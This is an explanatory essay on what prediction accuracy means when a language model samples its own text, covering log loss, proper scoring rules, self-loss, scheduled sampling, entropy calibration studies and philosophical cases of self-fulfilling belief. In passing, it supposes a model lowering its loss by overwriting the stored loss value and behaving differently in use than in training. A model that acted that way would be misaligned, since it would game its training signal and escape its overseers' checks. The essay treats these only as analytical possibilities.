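# What prediction accuracy means when a language model writes its own text

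## How a language model learns to predict and how it writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The network computes the probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training.

During training, developers run a language model over text that somebody has already written, so they can check each prediction against the piece of text that comes next. When the same model writes, the next piece does not exist until the model produces it. It is therefore far from obvious what "accurate prediction" means when a model writes its own text, or what the model would do then if it had accuracy as a goal.

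### Predicting text that already exists

The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. Common words are usually one token, while rare words are usually several. The prefix is all the tokens before the one the model has to predict. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) take the prefix "So long and thanks for" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. The network gives each word a raw score, which is 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. It always outputs a probability for every token, even when one token gets nearly all of the total.

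Suppose the passage in the training data continues with "all". This is the target token, the token that comes next in the existing text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the target. The training software computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target token. Here the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the passage had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats. A model that gave the target token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only indirectly, because all the probabilities sum to 1 and a higher total for the others leaves less for the target.

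The software then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way (gradient descent). This pushes the score of "all" up with a strength of 0.56, which is 1 minus its current probability of 0.44, and pushes each other score down with a strength equal to its current probability. The weights that feed into the scores shift to produce these changes. In practice, the software averages the loss over many positions in many passages before each adjustment.

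Suppose the passage "So long and thanks for" continues with "the", although the model gave "all" the highest probability. The next prefix is still "So long and thanks for the", because the software feeds in the true earlier tokens instead of the model's prediction. This practice, known as teacher forcing, allows the network to process every position of a passage in parallel and prevents a bad prediction at one position from affecting the input at the next.

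Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call teacher forcing "the implicit standard" for language models built on the transformer, the dominant network design. An older technique, scheduled sampling, departs from this standard by replacing some of the true earlier tokens with tokens that the model generated. Fahes and colleagues instead mix the network's internal representation of each true token with an average of all tokens, weighted by the model's own predictions. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a small Google model from 44.7% to 49.3%. The method mixes the model's predictions only into the input. It doesn't change the loss, and the target is still the token in the stored solution.

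A model's data loss is its average log loss on text it did not write. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines it formally for human text as the expected value of minus the log of the model's probability for a response, where a prompt is drawn first and the response is then drawn from the true distribution of responses to that prompt. A lower data loss means that the model, on average, gave more probability to what people wrote.

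### Why the true frequencies score best

How low can the data loss go? Consider the prefix "The weather today is", and suppose that in the training text it continues with "sunny" 60% of the time, "rainy" 30% and "odd" 10%. Take a model whose predicted probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In six cases out of ten it incurs a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511, in three cases −ln 0.3 = 1.204, and in one case −ln 0.1 = 2.303. The average is

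0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898 nats.

No other set of probabilities does as well on this text:

| Predicted sunny / rainy / odd | Average log loss (nats) | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10% | 0.898 | 0 |
| 50 / 35 / 15% | 0.921 | 0.023 |
| 80 / 15 / 5% | 1.003 | 0.105 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 98 / 1 / 1% | 1.854 | 0.956 |
| 100 / 0 / 0% | infinite | infinite |

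In the bottom rows, overconfidence in "sunny" worsens the overall score even though "sunny" is the most likely word. It improves the score slightly on passages where the next word is "sunny" but worsens it much more on the rest, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The remaining 0.898 nats is the entropy of the three-way distribution, which is the average log loss when the distribution is used to predict its own draws. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for three outcomes it peaks at 1.099 nats, when all are equally likely. The remaining loss is not a fault in the model, because someone who knew the exact frequencies but saw only those four words would still average 0.898 nats.

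No prediction can have a lower average log loss than the true frequencies. If q is the frequency of each continuation in the text and p is the probability that the model gives it, the average log loss exceeds the entropy by the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the possible continuations. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It cannot be negative because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Taking x = p/q, the sum of q × ln(p/q) is at most the sum of q × (p/q − 1), which is the sum of the p's minus the sum of the q's. Both add up to 1, so the bound is zero. Since ln(q/p) = −ln(p/q), the excess is at least zero, and it equals zero only if p matches q for every continuation.

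The same result shows up in the training steps. Suppose the model predicts "sunny" at 80%, "rainy" at 15% and "odd" at 5%. Each sunny passage pushes the score of "sunny" up with strength 0.2, and each of the others pushes it down with strength 0.8. Sunny passages make up 0.6 of the text and the others 0.4, so the average push on "sunny" is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.2. The average push is +0.15 on "rainy" and +0.05 on "odd". In each case it equals the true frequency minus the predicted one, so it reaches zero when the two agree.

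Statisticians studied scoring rules long before language models existed, and much of that work came from weather forecasting. A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast against the outcome. It is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution of outcomes, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average. The log score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the search for proper scoring rules to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

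Many natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the score were the probability given to the outcome that occurred, with higher scores being better. The 60 / 30 / 10% forecast would average 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while a forecast of certain sunshine would average 0.60. Training on that rule would push a model towards predicting "sunny" every time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against intuitively appealing but improper rules and illustrate the problem with weather forecasts from the Pacific Northwest.

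This result for one prefix also holds for a whole corpus. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, the average log loss equals the divergence between the distribution of the training data and that of the model, plus the entropy of the data. The model cannot affect the entropy, so minimising the loss minimises the divergence. The "true" probability of 60% is the share of passages in which the word "sunny" follows the prefix, regardless of the actual weather.

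The data loss has its minimum at the true frequencies, but real training may also stop well short of it. Most long prefixes occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and teacher forcing can make this harder. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to find a route through a star-shaped graph, from the centre to a given end point. The first step is hard because the model must choose the right arm. Teacher forcing makes every later step easy, because the prefix contains the true earlier steps and the model need only look up the next point along the arm. The models learned to look up the next point but not to choose the right arm, even on problems drawn from the same distribution as their training data.

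### Writing

To write, the model starts from a prefix that a user has typed, say "The weather today is" again. The network computes the same probabilities as before, 0.6 for "sunny", 0.3 for "rainy" and 0.1 for "odd". The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It might pick a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "sunny" below 0.6, "rainy" from there to 0.9, and "odd" above that. If it draws "rainy", the software adds the word to the prefix, and the network computes new probabilities for what follows "The weather today is rainy". This process, called sampling, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text. A second run from the same prefix may differ from the first drawn token onwards.

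Developers often shift probability toward the likeliest tokens before drawing one. Jurafsky and Martin explain that each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that plain sampling picks one often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual remedy is to divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature, set below 1. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The drawn tokens then no longer follow the model's predicted probabilities exactly. Plain sampling, which uses a temperature of 1, is the simpler case to keep in mind.

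Sampling is a sensible way to use a predictor because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, if every next-token probability were exactly right, drawing one token at a time would produce whole texts with exactly the same frequencies as the original source. Repeated sampling matters more when the model is imperfect, since each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the standard calculation for a task with a single correct answer, in which an error rate of 1% per token gives a more than 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. They insist on distinguishing this problem, which arises when the model writes, from any failure to learn under teacher forcing.

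The network computes probabilities for the next token in the same way when writing as in training. In training, a stored passage already contains the token after "The weather today is", but in writing the software has to draw one using those probabilities. The software doesn't normally compute a loss when writing. It could take minus the log of the probability of each token it draws, and the average of that figure is the model's self-loss, but generating text doesn't require it. Without a loss to guide adjustments, the weights stay the same. A prompt can change the output, sometimes dramatically, but Jurafsky and Martin note that it does so only through the context and the network's temporary internal activity.

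Chat models go through further training after they have learned to predict. Part of it, instruction tuning, still uses log loss on stored answers. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, the response receives a reward score, and the software uses that score to adjust the weights. The score reflects whether the response solved a problem or pleased a rater, not whether it matched stored target tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts well-calibrated probabilities only for models trained on log loss, and warns that reinforcement learning can break the calibration. The simplest case is a model that has had only its first training and writes one sampled token after another with its weights frozen.

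### A predictor that values accuracy

A loss-valuing predictor is a hypothetical model that was trained on a loss and also has accurate prediction as a goal of its own. This differs from the goal of having a low number in the memory cell where the software stores the loss, which a model could achieve by overwriting the cell.

Whether training would ever produce a predictor that values low loss is an open question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" (cross-entropy is another name for average log loss) as one of several things a language model might be internally, along with a loose collection of heuristics and a simulator of human writers. Training uses the loss to change the model's weights, but the model need not represent the loss, let alone want to lower it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that different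 motivations can also produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour only in use. Even an excellent data loss therefore can't show whether a model values accuracy or is simply good at predicting.

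## Why a sampled token is neither right nor wrong

A model that is writing computes probabilities for the next token just as it does in training, and a next token then appears. It seems natural to grade the prediction in the same way too, by looking up how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. But in writing, the prediction itself helped to produce that token, and this undermines the grading:

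1. A prediction is accurate or inaccurate only by comparison with an answer that does not depend on the prediction.
2. When a model writes by plain sampling, the software draws the next token from the model's prediction, and no stored text supplies another one.
3. So no independent answer exists, and the sampled token is neither right nor wrong.

An answer can be independent of a prediction even if it does not exist yet. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow does not affect whether it rains. (Some beliefs do affect their own chance of being true, and they raise a similar problem.) Training text likewise stays the same whatever the model predicts. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this causal independence and argues that it does not hold for a model's own output, and that it is "not at all clear what a model that is predicting itself should output".

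Suppose the model predicts 60 / 30 / 10% for "sunny", "rainy" and "odd" after "The weather today is", and the software picks the random number 0.72. The software writes "rainy", because 0.72 lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If the model had predicted 98 / 1 / 1%, the same random number would have given "sunny", so the sampled word depends on the prediction. In a stored passage that continues with "rainy", the next word is fixed whatever the model predicts, and the 98 / 1 / 1% prediction would have had a loss of 4.605 nats.

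A sampled word can still be faulty in other ways. For example, if the model writes "rainy" when the sun is shining, the sentence is false. But the model gave probabilities for words, so the weather doesn't determine whether 30% was a good probability for "rainy".

### The loss of a model on its own samples

The software can still compute the self-loss, which is the model's average log loss on the tokens it samples. For a given prefix, a token with probability p is sampled with frequency p and has a loss of −ln p. The expected self-loss is therefore the sum of p × (−ln p) over all tokens, which is the entropy of the prediction.

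If q is the frequency of each continuation in the training text and p is the probability the model gives it, the data loss is the entropy of the text plus the sum of q × ln(q/p), which measures how badly the prediction fits. When the model samples its own text, p replaces q. The sum of p × ln(p/p) is zero for every possible prediction, so the loss is just the model's own entropy.

The same holds for whole texts. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) explains that a model that predicts one token after another defines a probability for every complete sequence. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so the token losses add up to its negative logarithm. Their expected total is the entropy of the model's distribution over sequences.

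In the weather example, self-loss and data loss can move in opposite directions:

| Predicted sunny / rainy / odd | Self-loss (nats) | Data loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10% | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 80 / 15 / 5% | 0.613 | 1.003 |
| 98 / 1 / 1% | 0.112 | 1.854 |
| 1 / 1 / 98% | 0.112 | 4.147 |
| 100 / 0 / 0% | 0 | infinite |

Changing the prediction from the true frequencies to 98 / 1 / 1% cuts the self-loss from 0.898 to 0.112 nats but more than doubles the data loss. The self-loss is exactly the same if the 98% goes to "odd", the rarest word in the text, so a model can have a low self-loss just by being predictable. The row with one third each has equal losses even though it gives all three words the wrong probability, so equal losses do not prove that the model has the frequencies right.

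Calibration also fails as a test. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. The 98 / 1 / 1% model is badly calibrated on the training text, where "sunny" follows 60% of the time, but perfectly calibrated on its own samples, because it writes "sunny" 98% of the time. Every other distribution is also calibrated on its own samples. Cao and colleagues use this fact in a derivation. They start from the usual definition for yes-or-no forecasts, in which the answer is yes in a fraction p of the cases where the model predicts p. They then replace p with the rate of yes among the model's own draws, which changes nothing because the two are always equal.

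The self-loss measures how widely a model spreads its probability, not how well the model fits anything outside itself.

### Is there an independent answer after all?

One might reply that the training text still contains the answer. In that text, "sunny" follows "The weather today is" in 60% of passages, whether a developer runs the prefix through the model in training or a user types it later. If the model gives "sunny" a probability of 98%, it is 38 percentage points too high in both cases.

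A prediction that a model makes while writing can be accurate or inaccurate about the frequencies in the training text, but the sampled token doesn't affect that comparison. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* grades models by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For 98 / 1 / 1% and 60 / 30 / 10%, the distance is (0.38 + 0.29 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.38. It is the same whether the software then draws "sunny", "rainy", "odd" or nothing.

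Judging a model's probabilities also requires deciding whether they should match the training frequencies. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) distinguishes estimating the distribution of text from predicting a correct response to a query, and argues that people now mostly use language models for the latter. Suppose that a fifth of the training passages asking for the capital of Australia continue with "Sydney". A model that gives "Sydney" a 20% probability then matches the text exactly, but it gives too much probability to a wrong answer. Sampling "Sydney" or "Canberra" from the model would not settle which standard applies.

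A second reply is that training never had a single correct token either. When a stored passage continues with "rainy", that word is one draw from a distribution in which "sunny" was more likely. On this view, if one random draw can serve as the target in training, another can serve as the target when the model writes its own text.

The difference is which distribution the token is drawn from. Suppose the model predicts 98 / 1 / 1% and the software trains it on stored passages, where "sunny" comes up 60% of the time. The average push on the score of "sunny" is then 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.98 = −0.38, which moves the model towards the text. If the software instead uses the model's own samples as targets, "sunny" comes up 98% of the time, and the average push is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.98 = 0. The average is also zero for any other prediction. Single samples still move the weights at random, but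 on average they contain no information about how the prediction should change. (Training a model to lower its self-loss would take a different calculation, which also counts the effect of the weights on which tokens come up.) An accuracy score therefore needs a token drawn from some distribution other than the prediction, though there need not be a uniquely correct token.

We also can't judge a prediction by the training text alone when the model has written a prefix that never occurs there. A token's frequency after a prefix is the number of times the token follows the prefix divided by the number of times the prefix occurs, which for a new prefix is zero divided by zero. A few dozen sampled tokens are usually enough to produce such a prefix. What counts as an accurate prediction after it depends on how we extend the data to passages it doesn't contain.

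A perfect predictor would never write anything that the source of the training text could not have produced, because its samples would have the same distribution as that text. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* accepts this but shows that it implies little about a model that is merely very good. Suppose we add a token to a good model's vocabulary that occurs nowhere in the training text. At every step until this token has come up once, the model gives it a probability of 1% and scales down the rest. This adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, to the data loss. But the new token has a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 sampled tokens. What the model does after that has no effect on its data loss, because no stored text contains the token.

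The same source gives a case in which the data loss need not rise. Suppose that every text starts with 30 tokens that encode a cryptographic hash of the next 30 tokens, which are random. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When the model reads a stored text, it can check that the two halves match. When it writes, it can't find tokens that fit the hash, so the halves will almost certainly disagree. The model could therefore behave normally after a match and in any way after a mismatch, with practically the same data loss. These constructed examples show what a good data loss permits, which may be far from what training tends to produce. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often come to recognise that they are generating text, but it offers this as personal experience, and commenters asked for a reproducible demonstration.

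### Borrowing the answer from a stored text

Developers could try to restore an independent answer by letting the model write part of the prefix while still scoring it against a stored token. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) did this to address exposure bias, a mismatch between training and generation. Under teacher forcing, a model trains only on prefixes that people wrote. When it later generates text, an early mistake can leave it with a prefix unlike those it trained on, which leads to further mistakes.

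For each token of a training passage, scheduled sampling puts the true token in the prefix with probability ε and otherwise inserts a token sampled from the model. ε starts high, so that an untrained model doesn't have to learn from its own gibberish, and then falls on a schedule. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the loss is the same as in ordinary training and that only the tokens in the prefix change.

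Although the stored token is independent of the model's prediction, Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that it is the right continuation of the stored text, not of the prefix the model sampled. Suppose the training data consist of two texts, "hot tea" and "cold beer", in equal numbers. A model trained in the ordinary way learns that "tea" always follows "hot". If the software instead replaces the first word with a sample from the model, that word is "hot" half the time, regardless of which text the software is reading. When the text is "cold beer", the prefix is "hot" and the target is "beer". A sampled "hot" therefore precedes each drink half the time, so the model gets the lowest loss on these pairs by giving each drink 50%, and it unlearns the link between "hot" and "tea".

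If the software keeps the true first word with probability ε and otherwise samples one, the best probability to give "tea" after "hot" is (1 + ε)/2. That is 100% when the software always keeps the true word, 75% when it keeps it half the time and 50% when it never does. Huszár proves for pairs of symbols in general that, as ε falls to zero, the scheduled sampling loss reaches its minimum when the model treats the two symbols as unrelated and gets the frequency of each one right. The method is an improper scoring rule because the true distribution does not get the best score. Huszár suggests that it pushes a model towards learning which words are common at each position while ignoring the words before them.

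Yet scheduled sampling improved results when Bengio and colleagues tested it. They trained a network to caption photographs and scored its captions by their overlap with human ones. Scheduled sampling raised the score on one such measure, CIDEr, from 89.5 with ordinary training to 92.1, and it helped them win a captioning competition in 2015. On a task that involved identifying the grammatical structure of sentences, it raised the accuracy score from 86.5 to 88.1. Huszár speculated that the method worked because training stopped before the model reached the bad optimum.

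Two of the original results fit Huszár's analysis quite well. When Bengio and colleagues used only sampled tokens in the prefix, the CIDEr score fell to 49.7, and the output on the grammar task was often not a valid structure. When they inserted words chosen uniformly at random instead, the score was 90.9, still above ordinary training. So about half of the gain may have come from noise in the prefix rather than from practice at continuing the model's own text. Errors in the prefix may also matter less in captioning, because the network receives the photograph before the first word and can carry information from it forward. A picture of a teacup could make "tea" likely even after the wrong adjective. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposes a rival method, says that scheduled sampling improves some tasks but accepts that it would not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data.

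A stored target would fit a sampled prefix only if somebody had written a continuation of that exact prefix. Huszár's proposal uses no targets. It measures how surprising the model's output would be, on average, to a reader who knows the true distribution. This average is the sum of p × (−ln q), where p is now the model's probability and q is the true one. In the weather example, it is 0.898 for a model that matches the true frequencies but only 0.536 for the 98 / 1 / 1% model, which mostly writes the likeliest word. Subtracting the model's entropy removes the advantage of overconfidence, giving 0 for the first model and 0.424 for the second. The result is a valid grade for the model's writing, but calculating it requires knowing q for everything the model might write. Huszár regards it as an ideal that developers can't use directly in training.

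### How self-loss and data loss separate in long texts

At any single prefix, the expected self-loss equals the entropy of the prediction. Over a long text, self-loss and data loss also differ in the prefixes they use, since the model computes self-loss after text it wrote and data loss after text people wrote. The two averages would be equal for a perfect predictor, but Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that they differ for real models.

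They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. It equals the number of equally likely choices that would produce the same loss. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long outputs, which correspond to a data loss of about 3.17 nats and a self-loss of about 4.11 nats. Three other models also had higher perplexity on their own long outputs than on human text.

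Could a sufficiently good data loss rule this out? Braverman and colleagues derived a bound on the gap for a slightly smoothed version of a model. If the data loss is within ε nats per token of the best possible (ε here is an error, not the coin of scheduled sampling), the text is T tokens long and the vocabulary has M tokens, then the gap per token is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T).

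For 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 48 nats. The entropy of a prediction over 50,000 tokens cannot exceed 10.8 nats, so the bound rules out nothing. Even an ε of 0.0001, far better than any real model is likely to reach, allows a gap of 4.8 nats. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives the same bound and also concludes that, in the worst case, a low loss on the data gives little control over what a model writes.

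Cao and colleagues measured the gap in 19 models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 410 million to 72 billion weights. They call a model entropy calibrated if its self-loss equals its data loss. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, along with the writing prompt or problem if there was one, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. For each kind of text, they compared the model's entropy at each step of its own continuation with its log loss at the same position in the human-written continuation, averaging over 5,000 examples.

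The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy on the models' own text kept rising. The gap between them was hardly smaller in larger models for articles and stories, where it shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05. For code, the power was roughly −0.3. Cao and colleagues calculate that at a power of −0.1, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much training data.

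Their explanation assumes that a model goes off course whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of writing such a token depends on how fast frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. If the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power 1/α − 1. In articles and stories, α is close to 1, so the power is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because there are always new rare tokens. In code, α is about 1.5, which gives a power of −0.33. The predictions are close to the measured values, but three datasets is a small number for confirming a law of this kind.

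The sample texts suggest that a model cannot use a rise in self-loss to detect its own errors without outside help. In continuations of Wikipedia articles by a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, passages with an entropy of around 2.5 nats per token read normally. Passages at 5 nats or more were incoherent, and one at 7.6 was a jumble of characters. But the passages below 1 nat included a long list of invented storms and a near-copy of an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. Good writing had neither the lowest self-loss nor the highest, and only a comparison with human text showed that 2.5 was about right. High entropy after a jumble of characters is not necessarily an error either, because a person predicting the next character would also be uncertain.

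Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced the self-loss. Instruction tuning usually did too, but it left the entropy of the largest models too low. Both changes raised the log loss on human text, as in the weather example. (Llama 3 was an exception for instruction tuning, possibly because of a software fault.) They also prove that, in principle, a procedure could close the gap without raising that loss if it could accurately predict how much entropy would follow each candidate token and adjust the probabilities accordingly. This is impractical because it would require a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

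### How a model's own text affects its planning

As a model writes more text, that text can also have the opposite effect and make its behaviour more settled. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) starts from the idea that text written by people is always slightly unfamiliar to a language model. A human prompt should therefore leave the model unsure how to continue, so that it falls back on its general expectations. As the model adds its own tokens, the prefix looks more like text it would write, and its plan for the rest should become more stable. Planning here means that the network's internal activity already contains information about tokens it will write later.

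In their first experiment, the researchers had a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. Each model produced 69 sequences with different starting heights. The researchers then tried to use the network's internal activity at each comma to predict the token eight places ahead. This worked better later in a sequence, when the activity accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the upcoming numbers for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

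The rise fits the theory, but it may instead come from repetition. The models always chose the most likely token, which tends to make a language model repeat itself, and a repeating sequence is easy to predict from any point in it. Each statistical fit also used thousands of activity values but only 69 sequences, so it could overfit even though the method penalises complicated fits.

In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues drew 64 numbers from a bell curve with a known mean between −50 and 50 and asked each model to continue the list with 64 more. They then gave the model only its own 64 numbers and asked for another 64. When the true mean was 10, the first number Llama wrote averaged −1.9 after the genuine sample and 9.4 after its own numbers. When the true mean was 50, the averages were 43.7 and 49.2.

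The other results are weaker. When the true mean was −30, Llama started further from it after its own numbers than after the genuine ones. For Qwen, the difference between the two starting points was not statistically significant at any of the seven means. The researchers could identify bias only because they had chosen the mean themselves, which gave them a standard independent of the model's output.

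These results seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who found that models became less certain as their own text accumulated. But the settings differ a great deal. Cao and colleagues mainly sampled articles, stories and code from models that had only learned to predict text. Yan and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for lists of numbers, which offer far fewer ways to stray, and instruction tuning by itself tends to lower entropy. Yan and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of whether plans also settle when a model writes free text.

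## Predictions that make themselves true

Some beliefs affect their own chance of being true, and philosophers disagree about what someone who aims at accuracy should believe in such cases. In Leap, an example Hilary Greaves gave in 2013, Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm, and being confident helps him succeed. His credence is his degree of belief that he will make it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If his credence is x, his chance of making it is also x.

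Whatever credence Bob has, it will match the chance. But he will either clear the gap or fall, so any credence between 0 and 1 will end up some distance from the truth. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, work out this distance using squared error, the measure behind Brier's scoring rule. If Bob clears the gap, which has probability x, the error is (1 − x)². If he falls, which has probability 1 − x, the error is x². The expected error is therefore

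x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This comes to 0.21 for a credence of 0.3, peaks at 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, and is zero only at 0 and 1. Greaves had conflicting intuitions, because only a credence of 0 or 1 guarantees a perfect match with what happens, but every credence is the right one to have given the chance it produces.

### From Bob to sampling

Greaves and the philosophers who responded wrote about people, so applying the case to language models goes beyond their work. Suppose a model gives "sunny" probability x and "rainy" probability 1 − x. Under plain sampling, the software writes "sunny" with frequency x, so the prediction matches the frequency it produces, whatever x is. The expected squared error is again x(1 − x) and, like the self-loss, it is zero only when one word is certain. A more predictable model therefore has a lower error, just as Bob can become more accurate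 by being sure that he will fall.

The comparison fails if developers change the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that predicts 60 / 30 / 10% writes the three words about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time, so its 60% is too low for "sunny". If the software always picks the most likely token, "sunny" appears every time. In Leap, the link between credence and chance is part of Bob's psychology, and nobody can adjust it separately.

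Bob also has beliefs, and Konek and Levinstein assume that he knows both his own credence and the rule connecting it to his chance of success. A language model outputs numbers that software uses to draw the next word at random. It isn't obvious that the model believes anything about the next word, or knows that its numbers will be used to choose that word. The network computes its probabilities the same way in training and in writing, so it could limit any use of the rule to its own writing only if the prefix showed which was happening.

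### Two ways to aim at accuracy

Suppose that Bob's credence is 0.3 and he wonders whether a different credence, y, would be more accurate. He could ask how accurate y would be if he adopted it, which would also change his chance of success to y. The expected squared error would then be y(1 − y). Or he could evaluate y against his present estimate of 30%, which gives an expected squared error of 0.3(1 − y)² + 0.7y².

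| Credence Bob considers (y) | Expected error if he adopts it | Expected error by his present estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The middle column shows conditional expected accuracy, which is the accuracy expected if Bob adopts the credence. By this standard he should become certain of either success or failure, and both are equally good. The right-hand column shows unconditional expected accuracy, by which his present credence is best and certainty of success is worst. If he had started at 0.8, 0.8 would have been best, because squared error is a strictly proper score. Any credence in Leap can therefore meet the unconditional standard.

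Greaves considered two versions of the conditional standard, borrowed from theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by how likely it is given that the person takes the action, while causal decision theory weighs it by how likely the action would make it. The two theories agree here because Bob's confidence is both a sign and a cause of success. Carr notes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that Greaves thought both theories were right to permit only confidence levels of 0 and 1. Richard Pettigrew has also developed a conditional theory.

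Konek and Levinstein defend the unconditional standard with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to change the list instead. If the detective writes down butter when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list because the world is supposed to fit them, while beliefs are like the record because they are supposed to fit the world. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

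On this view, a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, and its effects on the world don't count. Konek and Levinstein give the example of a God who believes that there is light when there is none. Even if the belief then causes light, it had no value as a belief until it was true, and it gets no credit for making itself true. They conclude that we should judge the act of adopting a credence by its consequences and the state of having one by its fit with the world. The first judgment is practical, "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie", and only the second concerns whether a belief is rational.

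They developed the distinction to deal with Imps, another of Greaves's cases. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her total expected squared error is at least 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out and she can predict this with certainty. Her total squared error is then 1, all of it from being wrong about the child she can see.

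Under the conditional standard, Emily should deceive herself. Konek and Levinstein reply that this may be the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but that the resulting state would be irrational. Her evidence would still show a child in front of her, so she ought to think a credence of 1 more accurate than the one she had. In Leap, every credence passes this test, because whatever credence Bob has, no other would fit his actual chances better.

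### Does belief aim at accuracy?

Carr agrees that Bob need not become certain, but argues that this undermines the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. The case in Carr's paper is a handstand. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing one will equal your credence that you will. Carr gives three reasons why a credence of 0.5 could be rational:

- You might have good evidence that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations, perhaps from experience or from a brain scan.
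- The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, so it seems reasonable for your credence to favour neither.
- It would be odd if the same evidence supported both complete confidence and complete disbelief, but nothing in between.

The first reason also applies quite well to a language model with frozen weights. If the model has always given "sunny" a 60% probability after a certain prefix, records of its past output are good evidence that it will write "sunny" 60% of the time after that prefix.

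The unconditional standard allows a credence of 0.5, but Carr argues that it can't be measuring the expected accuracy of anyone's actual belief. You know that if you become certain of success, you will succeed and your credence will be perfectly accurate. But if you start with a credence of 0.5, the unconditional standard gives certainty an expected squared error of 0.5, because it includes possibilities in which you fail, even though you wouldn't have been certain in them. The standard scores a credence as a mathematical object, even in situations where nobody holds it. Carr still prefers this standard, but thinks its defenders can't justify it by saying that belief aims at the truth.

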